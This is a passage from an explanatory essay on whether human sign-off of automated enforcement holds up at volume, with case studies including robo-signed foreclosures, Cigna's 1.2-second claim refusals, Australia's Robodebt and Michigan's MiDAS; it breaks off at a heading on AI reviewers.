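An audit requires a right answer for each case, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for many decisions nobody can establish one. This makes automation bias hard to prove in court, especially from a single decision. Establishing whether a debtor had already paid is fairly easy, but establishing whether a levy would cause hardship is much harder. For hardship, an agency could have two officials judge the same files separately, without seeing the software's output. If they disagree in 15% of cases, a reviewer who departs from the software in 15% of cases may be no less reliable than her colleagues, and one who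 almost never departs from it is probably not exercising the judgement the law requires.

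## What happens to review as cases multiply

Planting test cases, hiding the software's recommendation and calling a pension fund all take staff time. An agency that automates enforcement can soon take ten times as many actions, but it cannot train ten times as many reviewers that fast. Unless it reviews a smaller share of its actions, reviewers will have less time for each one.

### Staff, cases and minutes

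The number of reviewers an agency needs is:

staff = cases × share reviewed × minutes per review ÷ working minutes per person

Suppose an agency takes 10 million enforcement actions a year and a person spends six minutes reviewing each one, which is enough time to read a letter but not to call anyone about it. The reviews would take a million hours a year. If each reviewer spends 1,600 hours a year on cases, the agency would need 625 reviewers.

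If the agency automates further and takes 100 million actions, it needs 6,250 reviewers. If it keeps the original 625, each case gets 36 seconds. The agency can still truthfully tell owners that a person approves every action, but in 36 seconds that person can do little more than check that the name and the amount match.

When cases rise and staff numbers do not, either the share of cases reviewed or the minutes spent on each review must fall. If a person must approve every decision before it takes effect, the share stays at 100%, so the minutes per review fall. Review on request can keep the minutes per review the same by reducing the share of cases reviewed.

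If 2% of the original 10 million actions are wrong, 200,000 owners have a good case. Suppose 5% of them ask for a review, a rate between those at which people dispute YouTube claims and Medicare Advantage refusals, and 80% of those who ask succeed. The agency would then correct 8,000 errors and leave 192,000 in place.

Some owners will also object to correct actions. If 1% of them do, the office receives 108,000 requests, about nine in ten of them unfounded. At an hour each, it needs about 68 reviewers, roughly a ninth of the staff that prior approval takes. Prior approval would have to catch 37% of the wrong actions to correct as many per reviewer. Review on request is therefore good value for the agency, but this comparison leaves out the 192,000 uncorrected errors because they cost the agency nothing.

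### When requests outrun reviewers

Suppose a review office can decide 1,000 requests a week and receives 1,100. After a year, 5,200 people are waiting, and a new request takes more than five weeks to be decided if the office takes cases in order. American banks hold money levied by the IRS for three weeks before sending it to the agency, and the queue takes that long to clear after only 30 weeks. From then on, even an owner who objects on the first day of the hold gets her answer too late, unless the office moves such cases to the front.

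The queue remains after the surge ends. If requests fall back to 1,000 a week, it stays at 5,200 people, with new arrivals replacing those who leave. If requests fall to 900, the office needs another year to catch up.

An office with just enough staff also builds up a queue, because requests arrive in bunches. In the standard textbook model of one reviewer with random arrivals and cases of varying length, the average wait before she starts a case is u ÷ (1 − u) times the average case length, where u is the share of her time spent on cases. If she is busy 80% of the time, owners wait an average of four case lengths. At 95%, they wait 19. Waits are shorter in larger offices that are equally busy, but they also lengthen sharply near full capacity, so a manager who tries to keep every reviewer fully occupied will create a backlog.

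More complex cases lengthen the queue as extra cases do, because each review takes longer. If an office receives 1,000 requests a week and can decide them all at an average of 30 minutes each, a rise to 40 minutes means it can decide only 750. Its queue then grows by 250 a week even though no more people are objecting. Reviews can take longer when software bases a decision on two hundred factors where an official would have used three, or when an owner uses a chatbot that turns a one-page objection into nine pages.

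### Foreclosures signed by the hundred

The best-documented breakdown of human sign-off happened in home foreclosures and did not involve AI. In much of the United States, a lender must go to court to take a borrower's home, and an employee usually swears in an affidavit that the lender holds the mortgage and the borrower is behind on payments. Judges commonly decide these cases from the documents without a trial, so the outcome can depend heavily on whether the employee checked the facts.

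Around 2010, employees at several of the largest mortgage companies signed foreclosure documents without checking them. The inspector general of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development interviewed 22 people who signed affidavits at Wells Fargo. According to the resulting report, *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), some admitted signing up to 600 documents a day, or one every 48 seconds over an eight-hour day. Most checked only that their own names were typed correctly. The bank had given some of them the title "vice president of loan documentation" so that they could sign. One had previously worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller.

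The bank's managers knew that signers could not keep up. In March 2008 they cut the time for processing affidavits from 5–7 days to 1–2, and encouraged signers to set aside half an hour each morning. Signers often had more than 100 affidavits to finish by noon, so if they kept to the half hour, they had less than 18 seconds for each.

To find out how many staff the work needed, one manager and her team began a two-week study in which they read and verified each affidavit before signing it. Within days, so many affidavits had piled up that senior managers noticed. They ordered her to go back to signing documents unread rather than pay for the time the reviews took.

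Other companies worked in a similar way. ProPublica reported that Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified to signing 6,000 to 8,000, and possibly 10,000, foreclosure documents a month. A Chase employee, Beth Ann Cottrell, testified that she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge" of what she signed.

The HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012) reports that at Bank of America and Chase, the amounts borrowers supposedly owed were sometimes unsupported or wrongly calculated. The inspector general tested the paperwork and did not count wrongful foreclosures, and many of the borrowers named in unread affidavits were surely behind on their payments. In 2012 five companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. It required anyone who signs an affidavit to have reviewed reliable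 evidence of the default.

Regulators also tried to find the people harmed by the errors. Starting in 2011, they required 14 mortgage companies to hire outside consultants to review foreclosure files from 2009 and 2010. About 4.3 million borrowers were eligible, and by December 2012 the consultants had more than 800,000 loans to review, according to *Foreclosure Review* (2013), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

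These reviewers failed for a different reason. They were supposed to read everything, and DSNews reported that a file could run to 50 documents and more than 2,000 pages. They also had to apply the foreclosure laws of many states. If the average file took 20 hours, which is only a guess, reviewing 800,000 files would take 10,000 people a year. Borrowers who asked for a review when the request period opened waited nearly a year for any news.

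In January 2013 the regulators ended the reviews at 11 of the 14 companies and replaced them with payments that did not depend on whether a borrower had suffered harm. A later GAO report put the total at $3.9 billion in cash for about 4.4 million borrowers, an average of less than $900 each. Paying people quickly was a sensible response to a review that might have taken years, but families who had wrongly lost their homes never learned whether a reviewer would have found the foreclosure wrongful.

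### One lawyer, 130,000 lawsuits

Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a law firm in Georgia, sued people over unpaid consumer debts on behalf of banks and debt buyers. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, sued the firm in 2014, alleging that one of its lawyers had signed more than 130,000 lawsuits in two years. A lawyer who worked 1,600 hours a year and did nothing else would have had about 89 seconds for each one. The Fox Business article "Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sues debt collection firm for mass-produced law suits" gave the figure as 180,000, which would leave 64 seconds. The firm strongly denied the allegations.

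A lawyer's signature on a lawsuit indicates to the person sued that a professional thinks the claim is sound. Many people sued over small debts never respond, and a court can then rule for the collector by default and let it take their wages or money from their bank accounts. When people challenged the Hanna firm, it often dropped the case. It dropped more than 40,000 lawsuits in Georgia between 2009 and 2014. The regulator believes it frequently did so because it could not prove the debt.

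The firm chose to have automated processes and non-lawyers prepare its cases, and the caseload did not force it to. According to JD Supra, it allegedly filed more than 350,000 lawsuits between 2009 and 2013 with eight to 16 lawyers, who rarely spent more than a minute on each. If the lawyers had split the cases evenly, they would have had roughly 10 to 20 minutes for each lawsuit. Court appearances would have reduced that time, but probably left it well above a minute.

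The firm settled at the end of 2015 and paid a $3.1 million penalty. Under the order, it may not sue unless one of its lawyers has reviewed specific documents about the debt, and it must keep a record of that review. An inspector can check whether the record exists and compare the number of reviews with the hours the lawyers worked, which a signature alone would not allow.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

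Doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, reportedly signed much faster than Hanna's lawyer. Health insurance is not property, but a patient who loses a claim may have to pay the bill.

Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", for about 50 inexpensive tests and treatments. Software compares the code for the procedure with the code for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna pays automatically if they match, and a company doctor signs a refusal if they don't. ProPublica reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in all. At six minutes each, the same refusals would have kept about 112 doctors busy for the two months. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 at a time took ten seconds.

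Cheap sign-off also led Cigna to refuse more claims. Before PxDx, an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay small claims without reviewing them. In 2014 it added a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list after estimating that this would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million. The estimated saving was about $135 per refusal, and a proper review by a doctor would have cost at least that much.

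Cigna's reply is partly persuasive. In a 2023 statement, the company said the process uses simple code-matching software, not AI or an algorithm. According to Cigna's fuller account, the software pays 94% of the claims it checks, and the refusals are less than 1% of all the company's claims. Cigna says the reviews take place after treatment, so nobody goes without care. Doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and those in Cigna's network should not pass the cost on to patients. Cigna adds that the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and their members.

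A computer can compare two codes better than a tired doctor can, but Cigna refused claims as "not medically necessary", which is a judgement about a patient. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 vitamin D test, which found a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although only a test could have shown one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and sided with him. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

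Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case continue. Under their insurance plans, a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, since they used the software. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that if the 1.2-second allegation is true, the doctors could not even oversee the algorithm.

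At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so the ruling does not settle what Cigna did. The judge also removed three patients from this part of the case because Cigna showed that PxDx had not handled their claims. Cigna (2025) has since formally denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" or that its decisions broke the law. In August 2026 the lawyers were still questioning witnesses, according to Morbey and Nicholson's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the patients had not yet asked the judge to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected.

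### Traffic fines and credit reports

Speed cameras produce fines faster than police officers can write them, so some American states require an officer to approve each one. Maryland law requires an officer to sign a statement, based on the recorded images, that the vehicle broke the speed limit. In 2012 *The Baltimore Sun* reported that the city had fined a driver for doing 38 miles an hour while his car was stopped at a red light. An officer had approved the fine even though the photographs and video showed the car was stationary. An audit the newspaper later obtained put the cameras' 2012 error rate above 10%.

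In 2011 it emerged that about 2,000 of Baltimore's red-light camera tickets carried the electronic signature of an officer who had died the year before. Another officer may have checked the photographs, but the signature was no evidence of it. An officer who approves 1,000 tickets in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each. In that time she can notice that a car is parked if she compares two photographs, but not if she only reads the speed printed beside them.

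Credit bureaus also review disputes on request and face similar pressure. An American who finds someone else's debt on her credit report can dispute it, and the bureau must investigate, normally within 30 days. The CFPB reported in 2012 that people had disputed between 32 and 38 million items at the three largest bureaus the year before. The bureaus passed about 85% of these to the lenders that had supplied the information, mostly through a shared computer system that reduced each dispute to a short code, such as one meaning "not mine". For years the system could not forward the letters and receipts people sent as proof, though it now can.

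The lender typically compared the disputed entry with its own records. If the error came from those records, the entry matched and the lender confirmed the debt.

An American appeals court considered this kind of check in *Cushman v. Trans Union* (1997). Someone had opened credit cards in a student's name, and the credit bureau Trans Union verified the debts by asking the card companies whether their details matched its own. Its clerks earned $7.50 an hour and had to complete ten investigations an hour, so each dispute got six minutes and cost 75 cents in wages. The court held that once a consumer has disputed an entry, the bureau may have to look beyond the original source. It also allowed a jury to weigh the small cost of a better investigation against the harm of an error.

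These examples all came to light because a regulator, a reporter or a court investigated, and an office that hires enough reviewers seldom makes the news. The examples therefore show how sign-off fails under volume, but not how often. They also show that it can fail without AI. People signed affidavits and lawsuits they hadn't read because their employers gained from speed, and cheaper software lets more employers gain in the same way.

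### More staff or fewer cases

An agency can arrange review in ways that differ greatly in cost and in the errors they correct. The figures below continue the example of 10 million actions, 200,000 of them wrong. They assume that reviewers catch 40% of errors if they spend six minutes on a case and 80% if they spend an hour, and that software can flag a tenth of the cases that together contain 60% of the errors. These assumptions are all guesses, and the evidence that extra time helps reviewers is mixed.

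| Arrangement | Actions reviewed | Time for each | Reviewers | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10 million | 6 minutes | 625 | 80,000 |
| The riskiest tenth | 1 million | 60 minutes | 625 | 96,000 |
| On request | 108,000 | 60 minutes | 68 | 8,000 |
| A random sample | 3,000 | 60 minutes | 2 | 48 |

The most direct solution is to hire more reviewers, and for levies the cost is small relative to the debt. If a reviewer costs £40 an hour including overheads, half an hour of review costs £20, about 2% of Britain's average small tax debt of £950. Giving all 4.8 million small debtors half an hour each would take 1,500 people for a year. HMRC would not collect every debt, so the cost per pound collected would be higher, but a careful review before taking £950 is still reasonable. For a £40 fine, the same review would cost half the amount of the fine.

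Agencies also cannot clear a backlog quickly by hiring more reviewers. New staff need training, usually from the experienced reviewers who are most needed to work through the queue, so an office's capacity may fall before it rises.

An agency can instead use the formula to cap its number of cases. With 625 reviewers and a minimum of six minutes per case, it may take up to 10 million actions a year and must hire before taking more. The Hanna order works roughly like this, since each lawsuit now requires a lawyer's time. Under a cap, some debts go uncollected, and people who pay on time bear the cost. A cap suits levies, which can usually wait a month, but it would be dangerous for fraud locks, because a bank that had used up its quota would have to let thieves empty an account.

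### Sorting by risk

Reviewing only the cases most likely to be wrong looks like the best option in the table, and Germany's tax filters are meant to work this way. The same 625 people can then spend an hour on each of a million cases, which is long enough to read the file, call the owner and ask for a bank statement.

The gain depends on how well the filter identifies risky cases. If only 30% of the errors were in the tenth of cases it rated riskiest, reviewers who caught 80% of those would correct 48,000 errors, far fewer than if they reviewed every case briefly. A filter is also most likely to miss the errors it has in common with the software that proposed the action. If the matching program has merged two taxpayers who share a name and a birthday, the filter may rate the merged record as ordinary.

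Even with the better filter, 80,000 wrong actions are among the nine million cases that nobody opens. The owners affected are worse off than under a quick review of every case, which gave each of them at least a small chance of having the error caught. They also have no way of knowing whether the software selected their case for review.

An agency should also sort cases for review by how much the owner could lose. A 1% chance of wrongly taking someone's last £500 deserves a reviewer's time more than a 10% chance of wrongly adding £20 to a company's bill. Software can estimate the chance of error from past mistakes, but it will often lack the facts to judge the harm, such as whether the owner has other savings. Requiring a person to approve any levy on more than half the money in an account would partly make up for this.

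### What a sample can find

A random check like the one in Germany's tax offices needs few cases to find an error. If a share p of all actions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no wrong action is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agency that wants to be 95% sure of finding at least one sets that chance to 5%, which gives a sample of about 3 ÷ p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. It needs about 150 cases if 2% of actions are wrong, 300 if 1% are wrong, and 3,000 if 0.1% are wrong.

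The required sample size does not depend on the total number of actions, as long as that total is much larger than the sample. The same 150 cases are enough for 10,000 levies or 100 million, so sampling is the only kind of review that can continue with almost no extra work as automation increases the number of cases.

The rule assumes that investigators recognise every error they see. If they catch only half, the agency must double the sample. The sample is also sized to find only a single error, which does not show how common errors are. To estimate an error rate of about 2% to within half a percentage point, an agency needs roughly 3,000 cases. At an hour each, two people could review them in less than a year.

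Random samples often miss faults that affect a small group. Suppose that in 1,000 of 10 million actions, the software has merged the owner's records with a stranger's. A random sample of 3,000 actions has only about a 26% chance of including one of them. The agency could do better by drawing a separate sample from cases where such a fault is likely, such as owners who share a name and birthday with someone else, but it would have to suspect the fault first.

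The foreclosure reviews show how easily an organisation can get sampling wrong. Their main purpose was to find as many harmed borrowers as possible, but the regulators allowed the consultants to examine samples of some files. The regulators' guidance also left out key details of how to sample, and GAO found that this made it hard to judge how many borrowers had been harmed. Sampling could have estimated that number well if all the consultants had followed one method, but it could not have identified harmed borrowers whose files were not sampled.

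A sample leaves an individual owner in the same position. With 3,000 cases out of 10 million, her chance of being in it is three in 10,000. Of the 200,000 owners with wrong actions against them, about 60 would happen to get a thorough investigation. The agency could estimate fairly precisely how many others there were, but it wouldn't know who they were. None of them could use the result to prove her own case, and an official who has read that 98% of levies are correct may even take that as a reason to doubt her.

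## Whether a successful challenge changes the system

An owner who gets a wrong levy cancelled gets her money back, but the program that proposed it keeps running with the same rules. Other owners' cases change only if someone with authority over the program learns of the fault and chooses, or is forced, to fix it. That took years in two schemes, in Australia and Michigan, that used software to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. These were welfare schemes, but they also took tax refunds and other money that people already owned.

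### From one case to all of them

A court ruling can settle a question for everyone if other courts have to follow it. After a taxpayer won *Chai v. Commissioner* in 2017, the IRS had to show in other taxpayers' cases too that a supervisor had approved the penalty. But an agency can prevent such a ruling by conceding cases it expects to lose. If it loses before a tribunal whose decisions don't bind anyone else, only the agency can take the question to a higher court, because the owner has won and can't appeal.

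In a class action, one person sues on behalf of many with the same complaint. The agency cannot end the case by refunding one person, and claims too small to bring separately add up to enough to interest a lawyer. But the court has to accept that the cases are alike, and people who missed a deadline may get nothing. Class actions also mostly compensate people for past harm. Changing future practice usually requires a settlement, like the one in which Houston's school district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

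A regulator can order a change without waiting for an owner to sue, but the Dutch fine against Uber came six years after the complaint. Auditors who examine a random sample can find errors that nobody disputed, but often they can only recommend a fix. A public inquiry can demand documents and establish who knew about a fault, but governments tend to set one up after people have been harmed.

The quickest remedy is for the official in charge to switch the program off, which she can do in a day without a court finding it unlawful. Often, though, she has promised savings from it or works for a minister who has.

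### Robodebt

Australian social security payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From July 2015, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services used software to look for people who had under-reported their income. As the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) explains, the software took income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over a period, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average pointed to an overpayment, the person had to explain the difference. Anyone who did not give enough information owed a debt.

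Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight over the year, so the software would count A$500 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed. Under a simplified rule that cuts her benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, she would appear to owe A$2,600, though she owed nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady incomes, which people who move on and off benefits seldom have.

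Staff had once dealt with such mismatches by hand and could ask an employer for payslips, according to the official findings reprinted in barnoldlaw's blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Under Robodebt, the department left that work to recipients, who might need payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many cases as staff had previously handled in a year.

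The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of around A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them by methods that included deducting money from later benefits, taking tax refunds and drawing on bank accounts. Private collectors had incentives to remind people of these powers, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The Federal Court noted many documented deaths connected with the debts.

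Officials knew of the scheme's legal problem before it began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, pointed out that the law required the use of a person's actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. Ministers expected the budget package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

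These facts emerged from a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, which the government set up in August 2022. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". Holmes found that Morrison, who later became prime minister, had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why the legal advice had changed. Morrison rejected the finding.

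### Why winning did not stop it

Many people who challenged a Robodebt won. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, set debts aside in 2017, and other members ruled the same way. The department accepted the result in each case but kept using income averaging to calculate debts.

The department could do this because decisions by the tribunal's first tier bound it only in the case being decided, and the first tier did not publish its social security decisions. An appeal to the second tier would have made the dispute public, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, but the department did not appeal. Other debtors therefore had little chance of learning about the rulings. The Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" of the tribunal members.

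An agency may reasonably disagree with a tribunal member, since members disagree with one another, and a national program should not have to stop because one member thinks it unlawful. But the agency should then appeal, or at least announce that it won't follow the ruling. The IRS makes such announcements about some of the court cases it loses by publishing a notice of "nonacquiescence", so other taxpayers know that the point is worth contesting.

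The department's concessions also delayed a ruling in the Federal Court. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt there with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The department recalculated it as zero, which left the court with little to decide. Legal Aid brought another case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken. The government returned the refund, but Amato was still claiming interest on it, so the case continued. In November 2019 the government consented to a court declaration that Amato's debt was invalid. The same month, it stopped raising debts based on averages alone.

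Complaints from inside and outside the department had not achieved this. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the department's head in 2017 that the system was producing wrong debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme that year, but the Royal Commission found that officials had deceived the Ombudsman to get a favourable report. An outside investigator who relies on the agency for evidence can be misled as easily as a reviewer who sees only the agency's file.

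Alan Tudge, then the minister in charge of the department, responded to critics by using information about individual recipients in the media, which the Commission called an abuse of power. The Commission thought the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017 and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then, but the scheme ran for almost three more years.

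### What Australians recovered

Katherine Prygodicz and others began a class action in November 2019. A year later, the government agreed to repay the A$751 million it had collected (The Conversation). It also agreed to pay A$112 million for interest and legal costs (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*). The Federal Court approved the deal in June 2021.

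The Royal Commission then released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a claim that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In 2024 two members of the class sought permission to appeal against their own settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. It is the largest class action settlement in Australian history, according to AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

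Of that sum, A$475 million is compensation, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. People who paid more than they owed can take A$1,750 without proving any loss, or ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. When a Robodebt contributed to a person's death, their partner and close relatives can also claim if they became mentally ill as a result. If claims used up the whole fund, the roughly 125,000 people who registered would receive an average of about A$3,500 after the litigation funder took its A$35 million.

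That is less than a third of the people with unlawful debts. The first settlement had not required anyone to register, and one objector warned that poor and marginalised people might not realise they now had to register. The administrators expect to make the last payments by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

The scheme also lost money. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) put the cost at about A$565 million, while AAP's figure for 2026 is more than A$2.4 billion. The new settlement accounts for less than a third of the difference, so the two totals must include different costs.

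To give individual rulings more influence, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency bring tribunal decisions that raise significant issues to senior officials' attention, and that the tribunal publish them. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, must publish decisions that contain significant conclusions of law. It also has a panel whose guidance its members must take into account.

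Reform of automated decisions has been slower. The Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for these decisions and a body to audit them. An April 2026 opinion piece in The New Daily complained that "nothing has changed". It also objected that in newer programs a reviewer can only order a fresh assessment, after which the system decides again. If that is right, reviewers in those programs cannot correct even an individual decision.

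Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better and may help with systemic harm, but do little about its deeper structural causes. That seems fair, since a published ruling would not have removed the pressure to find A$1.7 billion.

### MiDAS

Michigan used software to accuse people of fraud as well as debt. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began handling unemployment claims in October 2013. It sent a questionnaire to people flagged for possible fraud and treated a missing reply or certain multiple-choice answers as fraud, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sixth Circuit, 2023). The finding became final unless the person protested within 30 days. State law allowed penalties of 400%, Associated Press (2017) reported, so someone accused of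 taking $2,000 by fraud could owe $10,000 in repayment and penalties, before interest.

The Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he had hidden information and owed $19,910. Bauserman protested in time, and the state's hearing office sent the case back to the agency. In June 2015 the agency took his tax refund before anyone there had considered the evidence. That September it declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money.

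Teddy Broe did not protest in time because the agency had put the notices in an online account he no longer used. It took his tax refunds in May 2015, although he had written to appeal the month before. It first rejected the appeal as late, then reversed itself in November and repaid him.

In August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting its MiDAS software decide fraud cases. IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* attributes the decision to pressure from the federal government and a federal lawsuit. The agency then re-examined every fraud finding that nobody had appealed and reported the final results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

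| How the agency first decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

News reports often give an error rate of 93%, which comes from the first 22,427 automated cases that the agency reviewed, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The final rate of 85% also needs careful reading, because in most reversals people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. They were wrongly accused of fraud and penalised for it, but some still owed the original overpayment.

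The table does not prove that investigators halved the error rate, because the agency did not assign cases at random, and those it referred to investigators may have had stronger evidence from the start. Either way, a 44% error rate is a very poor result for human review.

*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, covers about half of the cases that involved staff and suggests why so many were reversed. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a worker's wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged annual income. An investigator who relied on those averages had the same misleading evidence as the computer. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the method, and the agency then reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers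 often failed to do so, so some reversals may reflect missing evidence rather than innocence.

The review led to refunds of more than $20.8 million. The state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017). To settle the federal lawsuit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed to keep using trained staff for fraud decisions, to send findings by post as well as email, and to delay collection during appeals, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). A new state law also required a person to verify any finding of fraud.

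### Bauserman's lawsuit

Bauserman sued on behalf of everyone in the same position on 9 September 2015, three weeks before the agency cleared him. The refund did not end the case, because he claimed that the agency had taken his property without a fair hearing.

The parties first argued about whether he had filed his claim in time. Claims had to begin within six months of the harm, and the agency counted from its notice, which would have made his too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the harm occurs when the state first takes the property. That made his claim timely but excluded everyone whose money the agency had first taken before 9 March 2015, including many of the people MiDAS had accused earliest.

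In 2022 the court held, by four votes to three, that people can claim damages from the state for violations of the Michigan constitution unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. The majority reasoned that a right means little without a remedy. The benefits law let people appeal decisions about their benefits but gave them no redress for how the agency had taken their property. Two of the dissenting judges argued that only the legislature may create a right to damages. Their objection has some merit because legislators control the public funds that pay the damages, but under their approach the state could take property without a hearing and at most have to return it.

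The state settled for $20 million three months later, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began. About 3,200 people qualified, according to Bridge Michigan (2024), and their lawyer said all of them would recover more than they had lost. The agency had originally estimated that at least 40,000 people were affected.

### How the two corrections compare

| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
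|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | July 2015 to November 2019 | October 2013 to August 2015 |
| Who forced the halt | Debtors suing in the Federal Court | The federal government and a lawsuit |
| Money returned | About A$751 million | More than $20.8 million |
| Further payments | A$112 million, then up to A$475 million | $20 million |
| Last payments | Expected by July 2028 | Due in early 2024 |

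Individual appeals stopped neither scheme. In Michigan they resolved only 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total. MiDAS and the investigators together produced about 3,000 fraud findings a month, roughly 2,000 of which the agency later reversed. Refunds also came too late to help with the rent people had missed or the money they had borrowed in the meantime.

Either agency could have found its fault sooner by investigating a few cases. If 85% of automated findings were unsound, a random check of 20 would probably have found about 17 unsound ones. An agency could also commit to acting on the result, for example by pausing a program whenever at least 8 of 100 randomly chosen actions prove wrong. A program with a 2% error rate would reach that limit in only about one check in a thousand, but one with a 15% error rate would almost always reach it. Someone other than the official who promised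 the savings should decide when to restart the program.

A pause has a drawback, because some of the debts are real. Michigan's agency paid billions of dollars to fraudsters during the pandemic. It was also still mishandling honest claimants, even though it had switched off one faulty program. In 2025 it agreed to pay about $55 million to people it had approved for pandemic benefits and later told to repay the money, according to LegalReader's *Michigan Settles Pandemic-Era Unemployment Lawsuit* (2025).

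### Who took the blame

After an accident with a complex machine, people often blame the operator. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of someone with little control over either. One of Elish's examples is the Air France plane that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that height suddenly had to take over. Much of the public blame fell on them.

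An official with 36 seconds for each levy could easily become a crumple zone. But Robodebt and most MiDAS cases had no such official, and at first the blame fell on the people accused. They had to explain a discrepancy that the software had created, and the authorities treated those who couldn't as debtors or cheats. Elish's idea concerns operators, so applying it to claimants stretches it, but the effect was similar because accusing them protected the system from scrutiny.

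The Royal Commission later criticised ministers by name and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigated Morrison and five senior officials, including Kathryn Campbell, who had run the Department of Human Services (National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026). In approving the 2026 settlement, Justice Beach called Robodebt "a fiasco in public administration" and thought it would have been easy to hold the government liable for its officials' conduct. Because the claims never went to trial, no court decided whether any official had knowingly broken the law.

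Michigan reassigned the agency's director. A separate federal lawsuit named 19 agency staff and three contractors, but judges gradually narrowed the case. By 2023, four claimants remained, and two supervisors were asking for immunity. The Sixth Circuit granted it because those claimants had received notices months or years before losing any money, and no earlier ruling had clearly established that such notices were inadequate. The court did not decide whether the notices were constitutional.

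Taxpayers, including the victims, paid for both settlements. Australia's government funds the compensation there, and Michigan's legislature set aside the $20 million.

These cases show that blame doesn't always stay with the most junior person, but they may be exceptional. Each scheme had tens of thousands of victims or more, and the Royal Commission obtained over 958,000 documents. Nobody holds an inquiry of that kind into a single wrong levy. If a clerk signed the levy, the agency can blame her for the mistake, even if she saw only an averaged wage and had no time to ask for a payslip. She would be better protected if the agency had to record what the software showed her and how long she had to decide.

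## When AI does the reviewing as well

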